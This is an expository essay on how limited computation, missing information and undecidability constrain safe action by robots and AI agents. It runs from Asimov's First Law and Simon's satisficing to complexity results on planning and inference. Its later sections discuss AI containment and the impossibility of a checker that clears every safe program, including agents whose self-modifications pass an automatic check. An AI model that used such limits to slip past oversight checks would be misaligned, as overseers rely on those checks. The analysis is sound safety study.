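# Bounded rationality and imperfect prediction as limits on safe action by artificial agents

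## What an agent must foresee to act safely

An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do. The best-known rule for keeping such an agent safe is the First Law of Robotics, one of three laws that Isaac Asimov set out together in his 1942 short story "Runaround". It begins "A robot may not injure a human being" and also forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. The other two laws require a robot to obey orders and protect itself, but only when this doesn't conflict with the First Law.

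The law is phrased as a prohibition, but an agent can comply with it only by forecasting. Whether an act injures someone depends on what follows from it, and whether inaction lets someone come to harm depends on what the agent could have prevented. Each decision therefore requires at least two forecasts, one for acting and one for doing nothing, and in practice one for each option. A machine may have only a modest processor, a few sensors and perhaps a second to spare, which limits how good those forecasts can be. Decision-making with limited time, information and computing power is called *bounded rationality*.

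A delivery robot is rolling along a pavement at walking pace when its camera detects a child of about five near the kerb, a few metres ahead. The robot could carry on, stop, swing round the child on the road side, or sound its horn. Carrying on may crowd the child towards the road, and the horn may startle the child into it. Stopping would block the pavement, and a man with a pushchair may step into the road to get round the robot. If the child is about to run out after a ball and the robot could help, leaving the child alone also breaks the law.

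Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated Asimov's stories as thought experiments in engineering design. Clarke found that a robot in them often cannot take any action without some risk to a human, so it has to judge how much risk is tolerable, although the wording of the First Law allows none. In the earliest story, a robot snatches a girl from the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her, which is an injury on a literal reading but plainly the right thing to do. Another story removes the clause that forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction. A robot could then let a heavy weight fall towards a person, knowing it is fast and strong enough to catch the weight in time, and afterwards decide not to catch it. Its prediction that releasing the weight would cause no injury was correct only if it went on to catch the weight.

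Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, objects that the laws are a plot device that no technology can reproduce in a machine. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who admitted that he could not build them into his company's robots. Researchers can now at least score how well a model forecasts harm. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, used American emergency-department reports to generate 319 short written scenarios, each with a proposed action. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the action is to alert the grandmother. The model must pick the most likely injury, its severity, the effect of the action on the risk, and the severity of the remaining danger.

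Three leading models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The top models scored only 74% on the effect of an action and 66% on the remaining danger. Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores have probably changed. These models recognised dangerous scenes more easily than they worked out how a given action would change the danger, and the First Law requires both.

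### Computing, knowing and keeping up

To forecast anything, the robot needs a *world model*, an internal system that takes a candidate action and predicts its outcomes. It might be a physics simulation, a set of rules, or a neural network trained on video. At the kerb, three separate problems make it hard for the robot to forecast well.

One limit is that the robot cannot compute every consequence. Suppose its world model is flawless and it has five possible moves every half second. There are then about 10 million possible five-second plans and 95 trillion ten-second plans, without counting the choices the child and the drivers might make. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if a program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Checking every pair of people on the pavement for a possible collision is tractable, because twice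 as many people means roughly four times as many pairs. Checking every sequence of moves is not, because doubling the length of the plan squares the number of sequences.

A yes-or-no problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long the algorithm runs. The standard example is whether a given computer program will ever stop. Claims that a problem is undecidable, or merely slow to solve, usually rest on a *worst-case result*, a theorem about the hardest instances of a problem, which may reveal little about typical ones. A robot on an empty pavement may face an easy instance of a problem that is slow or impossible to solve in general.

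The robot also lacks some of the facts. A parked van hides the road beyond the child, and the robot's cameras can't show whether the child's mother is about to call out. Even complete knowledge of the present might not be enough to predict what an action will do. In lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) treat the physical world as non-deterministic for all practical purposes, meaning that an action has no single guaranteed effect. For example, the same turn of the wheels can have a different result on wet leaves.

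The situation changes while the robot is thinking. A computer science lecture from the National University of Singapore (2004) defines a static environment as one that stays unchanged while an agent deliberates. A street, unlike a crossword, is not static in this sense. A child one metre from the kerb, running at three metres a second, reaches the road in a third of a second. If the robot needs two seconds to find the best action, its choice will suit a scene that no longer exists. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), call such an agent calculatively rational, meaning that it eventually returns what would have been the rational choice when it began. Their example is a chess program that picks the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Acting too quickly is also risky, as Clarke notes, since a robot that pauses to analyse might discover a better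 rescue or notice that someone else is in greater danger.

A faster computer would help with some of these obstacles much more than others. It would directly ease the shortage of computation, but less than one might hope. At five moves per step, a machine a thousand times faster extends an exhaustive search by about four steps, or two seconds of plan. It makes no difference to an undecidable question. It does help when the scene changes during deliberation. If deliberation takes a fiftieth of a second instead of two seconds, the running child moves six centimetres in that time instead of six metres. Beyond that point the brakes set the limit, and extra processor speed helps very little. A faster processor can supply few of the missing facts. It can extract more from the same images, such as a ball's shadow under the van, but it cannot recover what no sensor recorded.

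In current systems, faster models also tend to have less foresight, because they are usually smaller. Jindal and colleagues found GPT-5-mini 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the likeliest injury, and 19% less accurate at judging whether a risk was severe. On a separate test of keeping to a robot's physical limits, longer thinking improved the answers of both large and small models, but it helps only when there is time for it. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports some progress in combining speed with accuracy. The robot-control model it describes, launched in July 2026, comes close to much larger models at finding the moment in a video when a critical event happens, and is four times as fast. Its average error was 0.96 seconds. In the paper's example of knowing when to stop pouring coffee, an error of about a second would only spill some coffee, but the running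 child covers nearly three metres in that time.

### Maximising and satisficing

The classical theory of rational choice has a clear answer to what the robot should do, which is to maximise *expected utility*. For each action *a*, the robot takes every outcome *s* that might follow, multiplies its value *V(s)* by its probability *P<sub>a</sub>(s)*, and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the largest total:

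max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> *V(s)* *P<sub>a</sub>(s)*

The same arithmetic applied only to harms gives *expected harm*, the sum of possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. If carrying on past the child has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an injury that the designers score at 10,000, and stopping has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a bump that they score at 2, the expected harms are 1 and 0.1. The robot should therefore stop, even though stopping is 500 times more likely to hurt somebody. Clarke observes that Asimov's stories are inconsistent about how to choose between a likely small harm and an unlikely grave one. Comparing expected harms decides between them, but somebody has to supply the scores and the probabilities, and Clarke's broader complaint is that most such probabilities are judgments rather than measurements.

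Perfect rationality "does not require omniscience", as Russell and Subramanian point out, because the agent takes the expectation over its own beliefs. A robot that cannot see behind a van can assign a probability to a car being there, act on it, turn out to be wrong, and still have chosen rationally. But a perfectly rational agent must also make the best choice at every instant. Choosing requires computation, which takes time, so Russell and Subramanian conclude that no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

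In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Herbert Simon (1978) recalled that he had at first described bounded rationality as whatever falls short of omniscience. He attributed the shortfall mostly to not knowing all the alternatives, uncertainty about outside events, and inability to calculate consequences. The robot at the kerb may also not know all its alternatives. If its search never turns up the option of sounding the horn, a perfect forecast of the options it has found will not help.

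*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) replaces the sum over all possible outcomes with a search. The chooser first decides which outcomes are good enough, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all fall in that set. It refines its forecasts only where they affect whether an action passes this test. If it examines actions one at a time, it takes the first that passes. Searching only until an option meets a preset standard, and then taking it, is called *satisficing*.

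Simon's example is the sale of a house. An owner who regards $15,000 as acceptable takes the first offer above it. To work out the best price to accept, the owner would need almost complete information about the probability of every later offer. An ordinary seller sets a high price, watches what offers come in and adjusts. Simon also tried the method on two chess positions. There were about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, but examining fewer than 100 of them was enough.

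That shortcut depends on a chess player being able to recognise many winning positions as clearly won without looking further. Similarly, when a robot is stationary at the kerb and a child is two metres away, the situation is recognisably safe as far as a collision between the two is concerned, and searching through the next ten moves would add little.

When no option meets a satisficer's standard, Simon lets the chooser either lower the standard or widen the search. A house seller can safely lower the standard, but a robot that lowers its standard for harm accepts more danger merely because the problem was hard. Widening the search looks better. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring very large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could compute. They were reluctant to stay within the listed options and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the uncertain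 event. For the robot, braking early is such an option, since its result depends less on what the child does next. Simon also allowed a separate minimum for each kind of pay-off, so a designer can require both a punctual delivery and a clear distance from the child without deciding how much extra risk each minute saved would justify.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon described a choice that every designer of such a robot still faces, between finding the optimum for a simplified world and finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. Neither approach is better in general. He and his colleagues had worked on production planning for a factory with uncertain sales. They assumed that costs followed a quadratic formula, which made the optimum easy to compute and meant that the decision depended only on expected future sales, not on the rest of the probability distribution. That simplification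 is often acceptable for a factory, but a robot that planned around the child's average path would ignore the most important event, a sudden dash into the road.

Russell and Subramanian argue that Simon's work describes real decision-makers well but gives no general method for designing one. They propose bounded optimality, which means looking for the best program a given machine can run in a given environment.

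### Predicting each harm or restricting the agent

Simon lists several ways to make an unmanageable decision manageable. One is satisficing, and another is to replace an abstract goal with tangible subgoals whose achievement can be observed and measured. For example, "avoid harm" might become "stay a metre from pedestrians and below four kilometres an hour". A robot can follow that instruction by measuring distance and speed, without having to forecast injuries.

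Safety can therefore come from prediction or restriction. If it depends on prediction, the robot must foresee that a manoeuvre will injure a child and pick another, so any wrong prediction can lead to harm. With restriction, the designers limit the robot's speed, weight, force, location or permissions, which prevents whole classes of harm whatever the world model predicts. For example, a 30-kilogram robot carries 15 joules of energy into a collision at one metre a second and 135 joules at three metres a second. A motor that cannot exceed the lower speed protects a child even if the camera missed them.

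Restricting robots still requires foresight. The designers had to predict that slow, light robots seldom cause serious injury, but they could do so once, with test data and months to think. Clarke gives surgery as an extreme case. It involves trade-offs between lives that a robot under the First Law may be unable to judge, so the practical solution is to keep robots out of the operating theatre.

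Making a robot too slow and weak to hurt a child mainly makes it harder for the robot to obey the inaction half of the First Law, because it is then also too slow and weak to pull a child back from the road. (The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni reworked the law in 1994 into conditions that a planning program can check.) A robot can also meet a subgoal without serving the purpose behind it, as when it keeps its required metre of distance from a child who is walking into traffic. Simon studied a similar problem in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two managers apparently agreed on the aims of the city's playgrounds but fought over the budget because one saw a playground as a green space to maintain and the other as a place for supervised play.

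Current robots combine safeguards that require prediction with safeguards that don't. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a system that brings a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. That rule requires detecting a person but not forecasting what would happen next. The same release introduced a test of whether the model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is uncertain, and both behaviours require prediction. A stopping rule that relies on a learned detector is also a weaker safeguard than a slow motor, because it fails whenever the detector does. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* (Google DeepMind) calls the company's own version of the feature ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), also bars users from safety-critical uses,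 including transportation and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. This restriction would seem to cover a delivery robot passing children at a kerb.

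## Why there are too many consequences to compute

A robot that relies on prediction must forecast the outcome of each option and then compare the outcomes. Either step can require more computation than any machine has. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines both steps using complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

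Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, starts with an artificially easy version of the task. The agent can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly and correctly rates the outcome of any action. The agent then only has to compare the ratings.

### Comparing plans when the outcomes are known

Picking the best single action is then easy. The agent asks one question per action, and Stenseke's procedure takes 3 + 5*n* machine operations for *n* actions, so doubling the number of actions roughly doubles the time. Rating each outcome separately for pleasure, fairness and trust only triples the number of questions.

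The trouble starts when actions interact. Stenseke's example is a salad bar where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple are each delicious and together disgusting. At the kerb, sounding the horn may be harmless, and so may swinging round the child on the road side, but doing both may send a startled child into the robot's path. Ratings of single actions no longer settle the matter, and the robot has to ask about every combination. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 of them. A diner who imagined one salad a second would need 34 years to get through a bar with 30 ingredients. At a billion salads a second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke's text has 37 billion years, which is a slip.)

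Order matters as well, because stopping and then sounding the horn is a different plan from sounding the horn and then stopping. The number of ordered plans that use *k* of the *n* actions, each at most once, is *n*!/(*n* − *k*)!, where *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. The total for all lengths from 1 to *n* is almost exactly *e* × *n*!, where *e* is about 2.718.

| Actions available | Combinations | Ordered plans |
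|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

At a billion evaluations a second, a computer would check every combination of 20 actions in a thousandth of a second, but checking every ordered plan would take about 210 years. The robot's task would be even harder in practice, because Stenseke's set-up forbids repeating an action and assumes that the world doesn't change during the calculation.

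Limiting the length of plans sharply reduces their number. Twenty actions give only 400 ordered plans of one or two steps, and 1,984,000 plans of up to five steps, which the same computer could rate in two thousandths of a second. But a robot limited to five steps misses any harm that takes six steps to arrive.

If each plan's value is unrelated to the others', these totals are unavoidable. Any plan the robot skips might be the best one, so no program can be sure of finding the best plan without checking them all. Real outcomes are less arbitrary, since a world model is a fairly short program that generates all the ratings, and a good search might exploit regularities in it. Whether a search can always do so is one of the main open questions in computer science.

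That question concerns a class of yes-or-no problems called *NP*. A problem is in NP if checking a proposed solution is tractable. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be made true or false so that every condition in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is met. Checking an assignment takes one pass through the list, but finding one may take far longer. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Stenseke notes that choosing the best salad is NP-hard. Many planning problems are *PSPACE-complete*, which is probably worse. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

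The robot could perhaps leave the search to something else and only judge the plan it receives. Reynolds (2005) made an early analysis of how much computation it takes to judge actions, and Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2020) did the same for plans. Stenseke calls both attempts embryonic, but the results on plans show that the difficulty depends heavily on the moral principle. If certain acts are forbidden, the robot checks the plan for them, which takes time proportional to the plan's length. Under utilitarianism, judging a plan is PSPACE-complete. It is as hard as searching, because the robot cannot know that a plan is the best available without knowing what all the other plans would have achieved.

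Principles based on avoiding harm fall in between. Lindner and colleagues found them *co-NP-complete*, which means that a "yes" may be hard to check even though a "no" is easy. Someone can show that a plan does avoidable harm by naming one set of steps that the robot could have left out to prevent it. To show that the plan does none, the robot may have to consider every set of steps it could leave out, and a 20-step plan has about a million. This makes the First Law hard to program, since a safe robot needs to know that its plan does no avoidable harm before it moves.

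### Estimating outcomes without an oracle

Robots have no oracle, so they must estimate outcomes with their own world models. Stenseke analyses a common kind, the *Bayesian network*, which is a diagram of causes and effects in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depends only on its direct causes. His example has eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the staff at a station are stressed, whether a trolley runs away and whether the trolley is heading for five people. Eight yes-or-no variables have 256 joint states, so a complete table would need 255 separate probabilities, while the network needs 22.

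A compact network can still be very slow to use. The obvious way to find the chance that the trolley is heading for five people is to add up the probabilities of all the joint states in which that is true, but the number of joint states doubles with each new variable. Cooper proved in 1990 that computing such probabilities exactly is NP-hard for networks in general.

We can see why by encoding a 3-SAT puzzle as a network. Each variable becomes a fair coin toss. Each condition becomes a node that is true if the tosses satisfy it, and a final node is true only if all the conditions are. The final node has a probability above zero of being true exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for computing exact probabilities would therefore solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

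Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that accepting a rough answer doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose a method is guaranteed only to be right within a factor of ten. A puzzle with 100 variables and a single solution gives the final node a probability of about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup>, while a puzzle with no solution gives it zero. The method's estimate would have to be above zero for the first puzzle and exactly zero for the second, so it would still tell the two apart.

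An error measured in percentage points is easier to guarantee when there are no observations to account for. The robot can simulate the scene 10,000 times, count the collisions, and usually be within one percentage point of the model's true collision probability, however many variables there are. But if that probability is 1 in 100,000, about nine times out of ten the simulations will contain no collisions, and the robot cannot distinguish a small risk of killing a child from no risk. Once the robot has seen a ball roll out from under the van, it has to discard every simulation in which that doesn't happen, which may be nearly all of them. Dagum and Luby also proved that guaranteeing even a fixed error in percentage points is NP-hard given arbitrary observations.

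The same two researchers later showed that good approximation is tractable if the network contains no probabilities very close to zero. That condition may be reasonable for a weather forecast, but it is a bad one for a robot near children, because the worst accidents are usually rare.

### Planning when part of the scene is hidden

So far the robot has followed a fixed plan. At a real kerb it will see more as it moves, so a sensible plan depends on what it sees. For example, the robot might edge forward, then stop if a car appears from behind the van. The standard model for this is a *partially observable Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, rewards, and probabilities for what the agent will observe in each state. Because the agent never sees the state itself, it maintains a *belief*, which is a probability for every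 state it might be in, and updates that belief after each observation.

This model accounts for the value of information. Edging forward half a metre may achieve nothing by itself and still be the best move, because it lets the camera see round the van. But accounting for observations greatly increases the number of possible plans. The robot at the kerb, choosing among five moves every half second, had about 10 million fixed five-second plans. Suppose it also sees either a car or no car after each move. A plan that responds to these observations must specify a move for each of 1,023 possible histories, so there are 5<sup>1,023</sup> such plans, or about 10<sup>715</sup>.

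Good algorithms don't list every possible consequence, but they still have limits. If a robot could see everything, it could work backwards from the end to find the best move in each state, in time polynomial in the number of states. However, that number doubles with every yes-or-no fact about the scene. With hidden states, planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987. If the number of steps is also unlimited, finding the best plan is undecidable, like the halting problem.

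Deciding where to look is hard even in very simple worlds. In Stenseke's example, a kindergarten has more children than babysitters. A babysitter learns what a child is up to only by attending to that child, while the others keep changing. A robot that can point its one good camera at only one of five pedestrians has much the same problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that finding the best policy is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, even when nothing happens by chance. Deciding whether any policy achieves a total reward above zero is equally hard, which rules out a useful approximation.

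### Settling for nearly the best

When the best answer is too hard to compute, an engineer will often accept one that is provably close to it. Suppose a city wants to station as few wardens as possible at road junctions, so that every street has a warden at one or both ends. Computer scientists call this problem Vertex Cover, and finding the minimum is NP-hard. One simple method is to pick any street without a warden, put one at each end, and repeat until every street is covered. The minimum must include at least one junction from each pair, so this method never uses more than twice as many wardens as necessary.

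For many problems of this kind, nobody knew whether a cleverer method could give a better guarantee. Many of the answers depended on Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which an OpenAI model proved in a result released on October 6, 2026. In a unique game, each condition links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If some assignment meets every condition, finding it is easy, since the solver can guess one value and follow the links. When a few conditions have to fail, the problem can be extremely hard "even if you're willing to settle for a poor approximation" (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, 2026).

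The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) reproduces the exact statement, which has two fractions that can each be as small as one likes. If both are 1% and each variable has enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which some assignment meets at least 99% of the conditions from one in which no assignment meets more than 1%.

Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a consequence, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite relaxation on many other problems. This standard technique solves an easier, smoothed-out version of a problem and converts the result back. The same release included direct proofs for the best-known cases. For Vertex Cover, it is NP-hard to guarantee a solution within any fixed factor of the optimum smaller than two, so the crude method with the wardens is essentially as good as a fast method can be, unless every problem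 in NP has a fast solution. For Max-Cut, which asks how to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them, the best guarantee is about 88% of the optimum.

The proof is limited evidence about robots because it concerns particular families of problems, and deciding whether to roll past a child is not obviously one of them. The existing guarantees also still hold, and a city could probably accept twice the minimum number of wardens. The results on Bayesian networks are more directly relevant to forecasting harm and do not depend on the conjecture.

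A percentage guarantee would also be of limited use for safety. Suppose a planner were guaranteed to achieve 88% of the best achievable value. The missing 12% might be a late delivery or an added chance of running somebody over. The guarantee would allow either, so the designer would still need to set a separate limit on harm.

### What is still unproved

An NP-hard problem has no fast general solution only if P ≠ NP, where *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved fast. Stenseke assumes that P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists do, but this was still unproved in late November 2026. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a public project that set 117 AI agents to work on the problem and finds no sign that they brought an answer closer.

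On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs concern the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the permanent has the same formula as the determinant, which computers calculate quickly, except that the minus signs become plus signs. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that researchers had regarded the result as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

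A month earlier, however, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about hardness, had turned out to be false. Trying every assignment of a 3-SAT puzzle with *n* variables takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, recalls a 1985 method that cuts this to about 1.618<sup>*n*</sup>. For 100 variables, that reduces the number of steps from about 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup>, but the growth is still exponential. The hypothesis held that some exponential growth of this kind was unavoidable. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponent in the new running time grows slightly more slowly than *n*. It is therefore wrong to treat "NP-hard" as meaning "takes exponential time", as many discussions of AI and ethics roughly do.

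The definition of tractability is a good guide to how problems scale, but not to what a robot's processor can do in half a second at the kerb. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the OpenAI algorithm falls back on exhaustive search for any input with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. A proof that P = NP might supply only an algorithm whose running time grows as *n*<sup>100</sup>, which counts as tractable but would be useless.

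### Whether a street is a hard case

Stenseke writes, "we firmly conclude that perfect moral machines are impossible". The results support him, assuming P ≠ NP, if a perfect machine is one that quickly finds the optimum in every possible situation. He also suggests that consequentialism, the view that outcomes decide which acts are right, may work better as an ideal than as a decision method. Worst-case results don't settle whether a robot can act safely in the situations it will meet, which is the more pressing question for a designer.

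Many networks are easy to compute with. If *n* variables form a chain, each influencing only the next, and each can take *v* values, the work grows as *n* × *v*<sup>2</sup>. A chain of 100 yes-or-no variables takes about 400 steps instead of 2<sup>100</sup>. Networks that are nearly trees are also manageable, and much of a street can be modeled this way, since a cyclist two blocks away has no influence on whether the child looks up. Programs for solving 3-SAT and related problems routinely handle problems with many thousands of variables that arise in checking computer chip designs.

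Stenseke argues that his simplified problems give a reasonable lower limit on the difficulty of real moral problems, because the real ones contain at least as much information. This looks doubtful, because extra information often makes a problem easier. For example, knowing the layout of a street rules out most of the places a car could come from. Nobody seems to have shown that the situations a delivery robot meets resemble the networks in the hardness proofs.

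The robot also doesn't need the best plan. If one plan in a hundred is safe enough, it can draw plans at random, and 300 draws will include a safe one about 95% of the time. This is true whether there are 64 plans or 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Simon's satisficing relies on this arithmetic, which means the large numbers in the table matter much less. But the robot still has to recognise a safe plan by estimating the chance of harm, so inference is a more serious obstacle than the number of plans.

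Learned heuristics often work very well too. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, has produced superhuman players of Go and the video game Dota 2. Stenseke points out that such games are simple to represent and have a clear score. A program can also lose millions of games while it learns, but a robot cannot make millions of mistakes while learning about children, except in a simulator.

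The best reply in Stenseke's defence is that someone has to simplify the network. Inference is fast on a sparse network, but, as he writes, nothing guarantees that the network includes the right causal relationships. Suppose that a robot's brakes slip on one encounter in 1,000, and that a child stumbles off the kerb on one encounter in 1,000. A model that treats these events as independent gives a one-in-a-million chance of both. If the same wet leaves cause both, the true chance could be as high as one in 1,000. The designers may have omitted the leaves because a shared cause links many variables and slows the calculation.

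An error like this is hard for the robot to notice, because the arithmetic on the reduced network is exact and finishes in time, and a faster processor would give the same wrong answer. But before the robot is on the street, its designers can spend weeks comparing the reduced network with a larger, slower one, looking in particular for shared causes that make several safeguards fail together. This comparison will find only the causes that somebody thought to include in the larger network.

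## Why no checker can clear every safe program

So far the robot has had to forecast people, vehicles and its own brakes, but many agents also have to predict what software will do. Suppose the company that owns the delivery robots uses an AI agent to manage the fleet. The agent writes and runs scripts that change routes and speed settings, and it starts other programs that keep running after it has moved on to another task. One faulty script could send forty robots into a road at once, so the agent has to work out what a script will do before running it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that also propose changes to their own code, with an automatic check that decides whether each change goes ahead.

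No checker can correctly sort all programs into safe and harmful ones, even though a script looks easier to predict than a child. The checker can read the script's whole text, which stays the same while the checker works. An ordinary script also does the same thing every time it gets the same input.

### The harming problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) defines the harming problem as deciding, for any program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. The paper proves that no checker can always finish and always answer correctly, because such a checker would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had already shown to be undecidable.

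Turing's result has a short proof. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program halts (finishes) on a given input. Someone could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If H's answer is yes, G runs forever, and if the answer is no, G halts. When G is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's answer about it. That makes H wrong about G, so H cannot exist.

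To get from halting to harm, take any program T and any input I, and write a program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. Carry out a routine that harms someone and takes a finite time.

Step 1 is only a calculation, so it can't hurt anyone, and step 2 starts only if step 1 finishes. The two-step program is therefore harmful exactly when T halts on I. Anyone with a harm checker could find out whether T halts on I by checking the two-step program, without running it. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there can be no harm checker.

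No method can always determine whether a program will ever reach its harmful routine, even when that routine is visible in the program's text. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from harm being a vague idea. In the fleet example, step 1 might be a long search for a better timetable and step 2 a command that sends the robots into the road.

Even short programs can be hard to judge. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of Turing machines (very simple model computers) with only five working states. One of them runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. In 2016, nobody had proved whether about 40 others would ever stop. An online collaboration settled all of them in 2024 by using separate methods for different families of machines, which is how people usually make progress when a problem has no general method.

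Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody could contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than any person, because it could run any program. This conclusion goes further than their proof, which shows that every checker fails on at least one program. A machine that can run any program may never run that one. A laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, yet people use laptops safely every day.

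The same construction works for almost any behaviour. If step 2 becomes "command a speed above four kilometres an hour", the program breaks the speed limit exactly when T halts. This is the idea behind Rice's theorem of 1953. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem this way: any non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A *semantic* property concerns what a program does, and *non-trivial* means that some programs have the property and others lack it. Semantic properties include whether a program ever outputs the letter X and whether an agent ever acts outside its permitted set of actions.

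The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, so a checker can always decide whether a script contains a motor command, although it cannot always decide whether the script will reach that command. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, concludes that they rule out 100% guarantees of security. Guarantees about some programs are still possible, as is high confidence about others.

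### What evidence can settle

Rice's theorem treats the answers "safe" and "harmful" alike, but "harmful" is easier to establish. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper that receives programs from an AI assistant and must decide from the code alone whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has the exact rules and no time limit. Every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check.

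If a program breaks the rule "never open the safe", running it long enough will reveal the violation. The number of steps this takes is a certificate that anyone can check by running the program for that many steps. Suppose some method could also eventually confirm every safe program and never confirm an unsafe one. The gatekeeper could run this method alongside the search for a violation, and exactly one of them would finish. The gatekeeper would then know whether the program was safe, which would solve the harming problem. Since that problem cannot be solved, no such method can exist, whatever kind of evidence it uses.

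Two other rules are harder to check, because we can't always confirm either that a program obeys them or that it breaks them. The first is confidentiality, which requires a program's published report to be the same whichever of two secret memos it received. If one run has published a word and the other has published nothing, the silent run may have leaked the secret, or it may just be slow. The other rule is that every customer must eventually get an answer. A finite record covers only finitely many customers, and a customer who is still waiting might get an answer tomorrow. Pérez-Acle connects this rule to the part of the First Law that forbids harm through inaction, since both require action. If a robot hits someone, its owner can prove that it did, but it is harder to prove that the robot's software will always come to somebody's aid.

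Many programs have certificates of safety, but Pérez-Acle describes one with no known certificate. It checks the even numbers in order from 4 and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. Pérez-Acle treats the conjecture as an open problem, and searches up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> have found no exception. The program is a few lines long and easy to read, but certifying it as safe would prove the conjecture.

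A similar program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians can restate as an inequality that must hold for every whole number. Nobody could have certified that program as safe until AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered that month. The program was just as safe before the proof, but no checker could confirm it.

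New proofs will let a checker clear more programs over time, but it will never clear every safe program. For any rulebook that never clears an unsafe program, someone can write a program that searches for its own certificate under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would open the safe, and the rulebook would have cleared an unsafe program. So there is no certificate, the search never ends, and the program is safe but uncleared. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook. Adding a special entry to clear it creates a new rulebook, and the same method then produces another safe program that the new rulebook cannot clear.

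Pérez-Acle concludes from this that a rule is easier to certify if compliance consists of something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A checker can confirm that from a finite record, and nothing the program does later can undo it. But a script can publish its statement and then send the robots into the road, so the rule must require something that actually prevents harm.

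### Time limits and finite machines

No real script runs forever. If the company stops every script after an hour, the checker only has to decide whether the script does anything forbidden within that hour. That question is decidable because the checker can run the script for an hour in a sandbox, a sealed environment where the script's commands can't affect anything outside.

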